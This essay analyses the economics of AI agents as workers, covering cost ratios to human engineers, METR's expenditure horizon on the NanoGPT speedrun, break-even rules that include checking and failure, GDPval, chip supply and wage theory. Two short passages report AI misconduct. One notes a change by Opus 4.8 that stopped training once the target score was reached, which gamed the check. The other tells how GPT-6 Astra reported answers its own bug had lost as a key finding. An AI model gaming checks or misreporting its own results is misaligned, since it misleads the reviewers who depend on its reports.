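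Something like this happened with GPT-5. Its successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of at least $10 per task to give a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. Across the models, the critic found that the method overstated the typical hourly cost of a successful run by a factor of 9 to 64. An error that large and variable could easily create or hide a trend.

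The critic calculated rates of $5 to $59 an hour using newer data and a simplified version of Ord's method. Even by this method, which the critic rejects, every model tested now costs less than the engineer's $120 an hour. The two sides disagree about how large the saving is.

The critic also tested whether progress depended on generous budgets, by assuming that an employer would pay no more than a fixed share of the human cost. For each task length, the critic multiplied the estimated chance that a model would succeed by the estimated chance that a successful run would stay within that limit. If a model succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks and 90% of those successes are within the limit, it delivers an affordable success 63% of the time. If it succeeds at 55% of two-hour tasks and 90% of those successes are within the limit, the figure is just under 50%. Its affordable time horizon, the task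 length at which the figure is exactly 50%, is therefore slightly less than two hours.

Limiting AI costs to between a quarter and one thirty-second of the human cost made little difference to the trend. Since 2024 the affordable horizon had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as it did with no limit, which amounts to 12- to 16-fold growth in a year. The tightest limit would be $3.75 an hour against Ord's engineer. It excluded some expensive models, which left fewer data points, but enough recent models qualified to estimate the trend.

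The token prices behind the 3% figure are one possible source of error. For most runs METR's data gave only the total number of tokens, so the critic assumed that half were input and half were output, and applied the average of the two prices listed by OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Those prices can be too high. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenRouter charged $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while Anthropic itself charged $3 and $15. The even split can also be wrong, because agents tend to read much more than they write. At Anthropic's prices, an even split averages $9 per million tokens, but the average falls to $4.20 if nine-tenths of the tokens are input. Both errors make agents look more expensive than they are. The critic compared the estimates with a few runs whose exact costs METR had recorded, and found them reasonable. Developers may be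 selling tokens at a loss, but they would have to be charging about a thirtieth of their costs for agents to be as expensive as human workers.

The focus on successful runs is a more serious weakness. A model may succeed mainly at tasks that are cheap for it, and a buyer can't pick those out in advance. Longer successful tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones, which the critic attributes largely to this selection. Counting failed runs raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on failures, but barely changed it for most other models. The ratio also stayed well below 1 for tasks that models completed 80% of the time, where selection can have less effect. Still, the cost of a failed run includes only what the agent spent before it stopped, and nobody knows how much more it would have needed to succeed.

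Success on a test can also overstate the value of the work. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. If the true prices were double the critic's estimates, half of all attempts failed, and half of the successes were unusable, the cost ratio would rise eightfold, to 24%, not counting the time people spend checking the work.

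The 3% figure is therefore stronger evidence that agents cost less than engineers on this kind of task than it is of the size of the gap. Ord's budgets still help a buyer decide when to stop a run, because a struggling agent may spend its whole budget, but they are a poor estimate of what finished work costs.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a clear test of success. Engineers normally spend much of their day finding out what the customer wants and which approaches won't work in the company's software. An agent without that knowledge may try many more wrong approaches, so its cost could grow faster than the length of the job.

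A steady ratio of AI cost to human cost is also hard to reconcile with the cost of record scores on fixed benchmarks, which rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The cost of having people answer the same questions hadn't changed, so the ratio for record scores must have risen. One likely explanation is that a record on a fixed test depends on the last few hard questions, where extra tokens help very little, whereas the critic looked at tasks that each model could already do about half the time. The first system to do a whole job at human level could resemble either case. The critic accepts that it could cost more than human labour, but expects cheap versions soon afterwards.

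### Open-ended research

Many jobs have no definite end point. An engineer who makes a program 1% faster can keep looking for another 1%, and an employer needs to know how much improvement each extra dollar buys. In July 2026 Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues at METR proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

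They tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The contest resembles real AI research more closely than most tests do, and some of its ideas are now used elsewhere. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, was developed for the contest and is now widely used.

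To estimate the cost of the human work, the METR researchers interviewed two leading contestants, who recalled working 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model that read the contestants' code gave a lower estimate, but it also underestimated the hours the two contestants remembered. Correcting for this raised its estimate to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which the researchers rounded to $2,500.

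The human work involved could be much more than the 142 hours counted. That figure leaves out about 500 hours that one contestant separately spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. It also leaves out the work of researchers elsewhere whose papers inspired some of the records.

The METR researchers then gave six models the code for a record set in March 2026. Each model could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and the chips. The researchers reran the improvements that the agents reported, because chance variation in training times can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

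The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of these two models' ideas were good enough to accept. He especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying how long each training step took. He rejected other ideas as brittle, including a change by Opus 4.8 that stopped training as soon as the model being trained reached the target score. The agents spent much of their remaining effort adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few adjustments.

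The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of the human alternative.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents are hardly worth using if people can find a 1% speed-up for $1,000, but if the same speed-up costs $10,000 with human workers, the agents are a good buy for any budget up to roughly that size. The researchers' wage estimate therefore matters as much as the quality of the models.

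With $10,000, a person working at the central rate would achieve about 4%, well over twice as much as Opus 4.8 did. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent quickly gathers the fruit it can reach, such as better settings and well-known tricks, but spending more then adds very little because a second agent of the same kind reaches for the same apples. People start more slowly because they have to read the code and try ideas that fail, but they can later find different kinds of improvements. One contestant spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, most of which failed, and achieved a 3.1% gain. The same reasoning implies that agents will do worse on code that other agents have already improved, and the starting code here included at least one record written by an AI.

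An employer would want to stop paying an agent well before its expenditure horizon, because by that point the agent saves nothing. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for $1,000, when a person would have cost $2,500 in wages. The employer has saved $1,500. If the agent then needs another $2,250 to reach 1.3%, its total cost is $3,250, the same as a person's, and the saving is gone. The employer does best by using the agent for the first 1% and then handing the work to a person.

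Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, because the agents had constant access to a large number of chips and used them freely. For Opus 4.8, that would leave only about $330 to $990 of the $3,300 for the model itself, or 10 to 30% of what the matching human labour would cost. Both contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, often working on a single chip, and METR left this out of the human cost. Managing the experiments better would make the agents cheaper, but METR doubts it would change the expenditure horizon dramatically, since the agents had mostly run out of good ideas.

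### NVIDIA's computing bill

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied deep learning, told Axios that his team's compute cost far more than its employees. *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents this as evidence that AI costs companies more than human workers do.

Catanzaro's remark is compatible with a cost ratio of about 3% on software tasks. Ord's critic compared the cost of having a model and a person do the same task, whereas Catanzaro compared two totals in a team's budget. A team that develops AI needs a great deal of compute to train and test models, whoever designs the experiments, so its spending on compute doesn't show whether a model costs more than a person for the same work.

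Cheap work can also produce a large bill if people ask for a lot of it. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, after using leaderboards to encourage employees to adopt them. Whether the money was wasted depends on how much useful code the company got.

Catanzaro's remark, however, suggests a limit on what cheap AI labour could save in research. If a team spends $3 million a year on staff and $9 million on compute for experiments, replacing all the staff with free AI would cut its spending by only a quarter. To save more, the AI would have to get the same results from fewer experiments, but the agents in the NanoGPT contest used far more compute than their human competitors.

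## Adding the cost of failures and checking

A four-hour programming task costs $480 if an engineer does it at $120 an hour. An AI agent might attempt it for about $15, close to the 3% of human cost that Ord's critic found for successful runs. But the buyer also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check which attempts failed. With both included, the agent's work could easily cost a third as much as the engineer's.

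### The break-even rule

Let *c* be the compute cost of one attempt, *k* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it succeeds, and *H* what a person would charge for the task. Suppose the buyer tries the agent once and hands the task to a person if the result is no good. The buyer always pays c + k, and also pays H whenever the attempt fails, so

*average cost = c + k + (1 − p)H*

This is less than H, and using the agent saves money, when

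*c + k < pH*

The buyer could instead keep retrying until an attempt succeeds. That takes 1/p attempts on average, so an accepted result costs (c + k)/p, which is less than H under the same condition. Trying up to three times before calling a person also costs less than H under that condition, because the average cost lies between (c + k)/p and H.

Suppose the agent succeeds at half of its four-hour tasks, and an engineer needs half an hour, at a cost of $60, to check each attempt. Then pH is $240, and the agent saves money if its compute costs less than $180 per attempt. If compute costs $15, the agent saves $165 per attempt on average.

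| Approach | Average cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer does the task | $480 | none |
| One attempt, then the engineer if it fails | $315 | $165 |
| Retry until an attempt succeeds | $150 | $330 |

Checking accounts for $120 of the $150. Free compute would save only another $30, while an automatic test that replaced the engineer's check would save $120. The savings from automatic tests may be part of why agents caught on first in programming, where software can test much of the work, although passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a maintainer will accept it. If checking took two hours, k would be $240 and the agent would save nothing even with free compute. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful only if checking its work takes less than half as long as doing it.

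The $150 also depends on each attempt having the same chance of success, whatever happened before. An agent that failed because it lacked a skill, or because the instructions left something out, will probably fail again. In the extreme case, it always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the other half. One attempt, followed by the engineer if it fails, still costs $315 on average, but a buyer who only retried would never get the second half done. It makes more sense to apply the rule again after each failure. With c + k at $75, another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 75/480, or about 16%.

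### Errors that the checker misses

Suppose the half-hour check misses one bad result in ten, instead of catching them all as assumed so far. Out of 100 attempts, 50 are good and 5 of the bad ones get through, so the buyer pays $7,500 for 55 results. The missed errors make the agent look cheaper, at $136 per accepted result instead of $150 with perfect checking.

However, one in 11 of those results is wrong. If each wrong result does $5,000 of damage, the average cost rises by $455, to $591, and the engineer is cheaper. The agent saves money only if an undetected error costs less than about $3,780. More careful checking can also lower the total. If another 15 minutes of checking halved the share of wrong results that got through, the average cost would fall from $591 to $438.

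Engineers make mistakes too. If 2% of the engineer's results contained an equally damaging error, the engineer would cost $580 with those errors included, almost the same as the agent with the half-hour check. The comparison therefore needs an error rate for both, and people rarely measure the human one.

METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One reason is that nobody needs to check work that is always right. In the example with perfect checking, raising the success rate from 40% to 45% lowers the cost of an accepted result by about $21, from $188 to $167, while raising it from 95% to 100% lowers the cost by about $64, from $79 to $15. In practice, the buyer would have to do a lot of checking to know that the agent had become that reliable.

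### Cost-of-pass and GDPval

The simplest published version of this calculation omits the cost of checking. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer if attempts are independent. It then compares this with the cost of hiring a human expert and uses the cheaper option for each problem.

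By this measure, a more expensive model can cost less overall. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the average cost per problem was $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert available, but $14.67 with the cheaper GPT-4o mini and an expert, because GPT-4o mini failed so often that the expert had to do much of the work. Between May 2024 and February 2025, average costs halved about every seven months on AIME and every two and a half months on an easier set of problems.

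Erol and colleagues also show how ignoring the cost of checking can mislead. They told a small model to answer at random on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard four-option science questions. The model was right about a quarter of the time and cost almost nothing to run, so a correct answer appeared to cost $0.0002, compared with about $8 for the best model that wasn't guessing. But a buyer couldn't tell which answers were right. If an expert charged $20 to check each one, a correct answer would cost $80.

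Having models check their own answers would be much cheaper, but it seldom helped in these tests. Taking the majority vote of three or four answers didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of the six sets of problems. Asking a model to revise its answer lowered that cost by 25% on GPQA-Diamond but made no difference on four of the other five sets.

The best evidence on checking professional work comes from OpenAI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the cost estimates, the expert needed an average of almost seven hours, worth $361 at typical wages. Assessing a model's work took a reviewer 109 minutes, and that time was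 worth $86.

The table gives the expert's cost divided by the cost of using the model. A figure below 1 means that the model loses money.

| Model | Win rate against the expert | Running cost only | One attempt, then the expert | Retry until it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

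The break-even rule predicts which models save money. Running a model cost less than a dollar per task, so to break even it had to win about 24% of the time ($86 for a review divided by $361 for an expert). GPT-4o won less often than that, and the other models won more often. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than an expert when only the cost of running it is counted, but 1.6 times cheaper when reviews and retries are included. Even a model that won every time would be only about four times cheaper if someone still spent 109 minutes on each review.

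GPT-5 is now several generations old. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues had no cost figures for it. The calculation also understated the models' savings in several ways. It ignored that a professional can improve the instructions after a failed attempt, which should give the next one a better chance. It also left out the cost of reviewing the expert's work, and adding $86 for that would raise GPT-5's cost advantage from 1.6 times to 2 times.

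Beating an expert is also a stricter test than producing usable work. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its work on those tasks as unfit for use. If GPT-5 lost 61% of the time, about 18% of all its work was unusable. A usable result would then cost about $106 with retries, less than a third of what the expert costs.

About 3% of the losing work, or nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, was catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Examples include a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If each such mistake did $5,000 of damage, the expected damage from using the work unchecked would be about $90 a task, roughly what the review costs. In medicine or law the damage could be far greater, so the review would be cheap by comparison.

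Checking matters so much here because the tasks are long and running the model costs very little. But for small jobs, the model's price can determine whether it is worth using. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. A clerk who earns $25 an hour does a 12-minute job for $5, so a model that costs $6 to run on that job loses money even if it never fails.

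### Longer tasks

The compute cost, the checking cost and the human fee all grow roughly in proportion to the length of a task. If they do, (c + k)/H is the same for long and short tasks, and whether the agent saves money depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In 2025 Ord proposed a simple model, based on METR's data, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Getting through two hours is then like getting through one hour twice. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon,

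*p = 0.5^(task length ÷ T)*

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Gus Hamilton has since found that a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines fail, fits the same data about as well:

*p = 0.5^((task length ÷ T)^κ)*

When κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, an agent's chance of failing in the next hour falls the longer it has worked without failing. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord now thinks Hamilton is probably right that the failure rate declines during a task.

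A calculation posted online in February 2026 estimated costs under both curves. It is based on an agent with a five-hour horizon that uses $17.60 of compute for each hour the task would take a person, and an engineer who charges $150 an hour. In the version with checking, the engineer reviews each attempt in a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, which adds $30 per attempt for each hour of that time. If the agent retries until it succeeds, and κ is 0.7 for the Weibull curve, the costs are as follows.

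| Length of task | Success rate, Ord | Success rate, Weibull | AI cost, Ord | AI cost, Weibull | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 57% | 55% | $332 | $344 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 38% | $1,154 | $998 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | 21% | $7,000 | $3,640 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 5% | $487,000 | $37,200 | $6,000 |

The two curves give very different prices for a week's work, but no buyer would pay either. They give similar limits on the length of task worth giving the agent. Each attempt costs $47.60 for every $150 of human work, so the agent needs a success rate of at least 32% to break even. Its success rate falls below that for tasks longer than about 8 hours on Ord's curve and 10 hours on the Weibull curve. Even if compute were free, the limit on the Weibull curve would rise to only 17 hours, because the engineer would still have to check every attempt.

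The calculation's stated conclusion is that cheaper compute can't make agents economical for long tasks. That seems right for an agent with a fixed horizon, but horizons have been growing quickly. On the Weibull curve with these costs, the longest task worth giving to an agent is about twice its horizon, so a week-long (40-hour) task needs a horizon of about 20 hours. Reaching that from five hours requires two doublings. These would take 14 months at the seven-month doubling time used in the calculation, or about six months at the roughly three-month doubling time that Ord's critic found for affordable horizons.

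The author also argued that κ won't improve much until models can learn during a task, as people do. An engineer two days into a project knows which approaches have failed and why, whereas an agent has to work from a growing record of its earlier steps. Hamilton found no sign that larger models had a lower κ, though the analysis covered few models and had wide margins of error. The worry is reasonable, but the limit can change a lot even if κ doesn't. If the agent had the human κ of 0.37 but kept its five-hour horizon, its success rate on week-long tasks would rise to 22%, still short of the 32% it needs.

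Both curves also treat a long task as one attempt that nobody checks until the end. If an engineer could split the week's work into 20 two-hour pieces and check each one, even Ord's curve would give a total of about $2,500. Spending half an hour specifying each piece would add $1,500, bringing the total to about $4,000, compared with the engineer's $6,000. So the enormous costs in the bottom row apply only to work that can't be divided this way, perhaps because a mistake in one piece shows up only when the others are finished. Much of the best-paid work may be impossible to divide this way.

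### How often current models do acceptable work

The success rate varies more between tests than any other number in the rule. The Remote Labor Index, which the data company Scale AI helped create, gives agents whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. At that rate, on a $600 project, compute and checking together would have to cost less than $15, which pays for seven and a half minutes of an engineer's time. Some failures would have taken seconds to spot, since 36% of the failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, including truncated videos and empty folders. But another 46% weren't up to a professional standard, which usually takes a professional to judge.

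Those agents are more than a year old, and newer models do far better on other tests of office work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. If agents succeeded this often in a real office, they would save money even if checking their work took up to about 70% as long as the work itself.

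Epoch AI found much less of the models' work acceptable when it tested them on its own staff's tasks. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt per task, with no help. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

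One failure shows why checking can be slow. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up might well have believed it.

Newer models didn't change this conclusion a month later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tried those two models and four others on its work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so a high benchmark score is a poor guide to the success rate a buyer would get.

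An acceptance rate of zero would make retrying pointless, but the work may still be worth having if a person can repair it. In the four-hour example, the agent's attempt and the check cost $75, so the buyer saves money as long as the repairs take less than about 3 hours and 20 minutes. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier ones. The models were better, for instance, at proposing promising research directions than at designing an experiment that someone could run.

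Epoch already partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. It dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. A basic chart is also quick to check, so an occasional bad one wastes little time.

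## What the work would sell for as copies multiply

A buyer who can hire an engineer for $120 an hour won't pay more for the same work from an AI system, unless the system offers something the engineer can't. The wage of the worker it replaces is therefore a sensible first guess at the price, though it only really fits the first copies. Engineers earn $120 partly because they are scarce, and a developer with enough chips could add the equivalent of a million more within months.

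### Why the price could differ from the wage

Speed can make an hour of work worth far more than its wage. Suppose a stopped production line costs a factory $10,000 an hour, and an engineer would charge $600 and take five hours to find the fault. A system that found it in half an hour would save the factory $45,000 in downtime. Most office work isn't this urgent, but buyers would probably pay extra to have a contract reviewed overnight.

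A system can also work through the night without overtime pay, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Training is cheaper too. A firm that spends six months training an engineer gets one trained engineer, but a developer could copy a trained system thousands of times if it retained what it had learned on the job.

Developers with equally good systems, however, would undercut each other until the price was close to the running cost. Even a developer with no rivals has to lower its price to sell more copies, because the buyers with the most valuable work have already bought.

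Some customers also want a person to do the work. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the Google DeepMind economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When they believed it was the only copy, they bid much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. Believing there were 500 copies made them bid much less for the human-made print but didn't change their bids for the AI-made one. Imas thinks patients might similarly pay for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis, even if software did the rest of the doctor's job. The system would then earn only part of the doctor's fee. He adds that nobody has the data to say how many jobs are like this.

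### How many workers the chips could run

The price depends heavily on how many copies reach the market. A simple estimate is

*copies running at once = chips in use × share free for this work ÷ chips needed to match one person at work*

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Installation takes time, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. The total had tripled during the year, and another tripling would put 36 to 48 million in operation by the end of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI figure that implies about 44 million in July, though it may include unfinished sites. A reasonable round number for 2026 is 40 million.

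These are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s because it can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

The share of chips available to the new system is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 11 to 15% of those running, and finds that about half of its compute that year went to serving customers. A developer in that position could give the new system that half, or 5 to 7% of the world's chips, without renting more or cutting its research. It could then outbid other users for more, since the five leading developers together used less than half of the total. A quarter of the world's chips, or 10 million, seems a plausible share after a year or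 so.

If a copy needs 2.5 H100s to work at human speed, as in the central estimate based on the brain, 10 million chips can run 4 million copies at once. Each copy could work more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee, but demand will drop at night and machines will break down. If a copy works 6,000 hours a year, it does the work of three people, so 4 million copies do the work of 12 million. The idle hours raise the cost of compute from $6.85 to $10 per hour worked, because the developer pays rent on the chips all year.

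| H100s per copy | Copies running at once | Worker-equivalents | Compute cost per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 million | 120 million | $1 |
| 2.5 | 4 million | 12 million | $10 |
| 25 | 400,000 | 1.2 million | $100 |

For comparison, the world has about 30 million software engineers. Failures would reduce the number of worker-equivalents in every row. If half of the attempts were unusable, the middle row would have only 6 million.

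Counting tokens instead of chips gives a much higher number of copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how quickly NVIDIA's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. On long agent tasks, where the model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, the chips could process 64 billion tokens of input and 500 million of output a second. If an hour of human work takes two million tokens, that is enough for about 116 million copies. At that rate, a quarter of the world's AI computing power could have run about 73 million copies at the end of 2025, compared with 2 million by the chip-based method.

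Much of the difference may come from the choice of model, since a system that can do whole jobs might be much larger than Kimi K2.6 or use many more tokens. If it needed 20 million tokens for an hour's worth of work, the estimate of 73 million copies would fall to 7 million. The central estimate of 12 million worker-equivalents could still easily be too low.

At $50 an hour, one million worker-equivalents would bring in $100 billion a year, enough to count as an immediate payoff. The world already has enough chips to run that many copies, even if each needs 25 chips. But each copy would then cost $100 an hour in compute, so the developer would have to find a million jobs that pay more than $100 an hour. A high cost per copy is therefore a greater obstacle to early revenue than the number of chips.

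### Scarce chips and plentiful chips

While chips are scarce, there are too few copies of the system to do all the jobs worth giving it. Buyers compete for the copies, so the price stays close to what a human would be paid for the same work, minus the cost of checking the system's output.

Suppose the work sells for $50 an hour and compute costs $10. If several developers have equally good systems, the owners of the chips would receive most of the $40 difference, because the developers would compete for chips and bid up rents. In the central case, a developer could pay up to $13.70 an hour for each chip before it lost money, five times the rent of $2.74, and rents would rise towards that level. A developer with the only such system would keep much more of the $40, because it would only have to outbid people using chips for less valuable work. It could also protect itself from rising rents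 by signing long leases beforehand or by owning its chips.

Most developers don't own many AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s and for part of a second data centre. If the full $15 billion paid for the first alone, the rate would be $5.71 an hour for each H100-equivalent, about twice the market rent in October. The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of the second site, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price.

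Other signs of scarcity appeared in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand were growing 10-fold. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The newest chips could supply only 500 million a second on the longest tasks. Epoch AI expected ordinary users to move to smaller models as others outbid them for the best ones. The later reports of unsold servers show that such a shortage can ease within months, at least for a while.

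When chips are plentiful, developers have to look for less valuable work to keep them in use. In a simple example, buyers have 10 million full-time jobs in which an hour of work is worth $100, 30 million in which it is worth $50, and 100 million in which it is worth $20. Developers charge everyone the same price, compute costs $10 an hour, and the number of copies triples each year.

| Worker-equivalents available | Price per hour | Left after compute, per hour | Left after compute, per year |
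|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | $50 | $40 | $960 billion |
| 36 million | $50 | $40 | $2.9 trillion |
| 108 million | $20 | $10 | $2.2 trillion |
| 324 million | $10 | nothing | nothing |

With 12 million worker-equivalents, the developers can't sell all their capacity at $100, so they lower the price to $50 for everyone. With 324 million, there are more copies than jobs worth $20, and competition brings the price down to the cost of compute. Users then get nearly all the benefit. Total profits peak in the second year, even though the system works just as well in the fourth.

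In reality, the price would probably begin to fall sooner, because the people the copies replaced would look for other jobs and accept lower pay. Chip rents would also fall once the chips had no more valuable use, which would lower the cost of compute below $10. A developer without rivals could slow the fall in its revenue by charging law firms more than call centres for much the same system.

### Byrnes's puzzle

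The hard part is predicting how quickly the good jobs will run out. Byrnes, who thinks one gaming PC might be able to run an AGI, points out that two well-supported economic principles lead to opposite predictions.

One principle is that the amount of work is not fixed. When a country's population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do and labour keeps its value. Big cities have many workers and tend to pay them well. In Patel's interview, Imas recalls that the economist David Ricardo came to fear that the Industrial Revolution's machines would leave workers jobless. Machines did take over most of the jobs Ricardo knew, but the share of people of prime working age with a job is now close to a record high. By this reasoning, hundreds of millions of AI workers would also find valuable things to do, and the price of their work would stay high.

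The other principle is that when demand for a manufactured good rises, its price may jump at first but then falls, as manufacturers build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply. Solar panels became far cheaper as people bought more of them. If an AI worker is a rack of chips running software, manufacturers will keep making more until the price falls to the cost of making one.

An AI worker is both labour, which suggests a high price for its work, and a manufactured product, which suggests a low one. The price can't settle at both, and there are three ways to resolve the conflict.

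Demand may not grow as fast as the number of copies, and then the price would fall. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, describes Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so fast. Patel adds that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But he also points out that renting an H100 chip costs more now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have been made since. More capable models seem to have created valuable new uses for chips faster than manufacturers could add supply.

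Supply may instead fail to keep up with demand, perhaps for lack of electricity or memory chips. The price of the work then stays high, as it does for land in a city centre, and whoever owns the scarce input earns the extra income.

Both principles could also hold, and the price might never settle. Developers would earn large profits on each copy and spend them on chips to run more copies, and there would be new work for those copies as soon as they were running. The economy would have to grow extraordinarily fast for this to continue, and eventually it would run short of some physical resource.

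For an early human-level system, the timing of price changes matters more than the eventual price. Inventing new kinds of work and building chip factories both take years, so during the first year the number of chips is nearly fixed and most buyers want copies for work they already understand. The price that year therefore depends mainly on how many existing jobs the system can do well.

### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

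Restrepo works out where prices and wages would end up if the amount of compute kept growing. People and AI systems can both do each kind of work, with an AI system needing a fixed amount of compute to do what a person does in an hour. In his notation,

*work done = human labour + compute used ÷ α*

where α (alpha) is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour. It is larger for work that is harder to automate.

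His result follows from a comparison that any employer could make. Suppose the compute needed to do an hour of accounting costs $10. No employer will pay an accountant more than $10 an hour for the same work. If other uses of compute become more valuable and its cost rises to $50, the accountant can earn up to $50. When people and AI systems are both doing a kind of work, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute that the worker saves:

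*wage = value of one unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker*

People's work still has value when machines can do it, because a chip used for accounting can't be used for something else at the same time. Scarce compute also protects wages, since competition for chips makes it expensive to replace workers.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, such as producing energy or growing food, from work that needn't expand for the economy to grow, such as hospitality or the arts. He shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If only people did some part of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its value would rise until automating it became profitable. Some hospitality and art may remain entirely human, but those workers' wages would still be lower than the cost of the compute that could replace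 them, since otherwise employers would replace them.

Once AI systems do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as compute. Average wages end up higher than before AGI but stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. The price of compute settles at a constant level above zero, because the economy can spread additional compute over every kind of bottleneck work, so no single kind becomes glutted. This is an argument for Byrnes's first principle. However, Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and leaves out the cost of making chips, on which the second principle depends.

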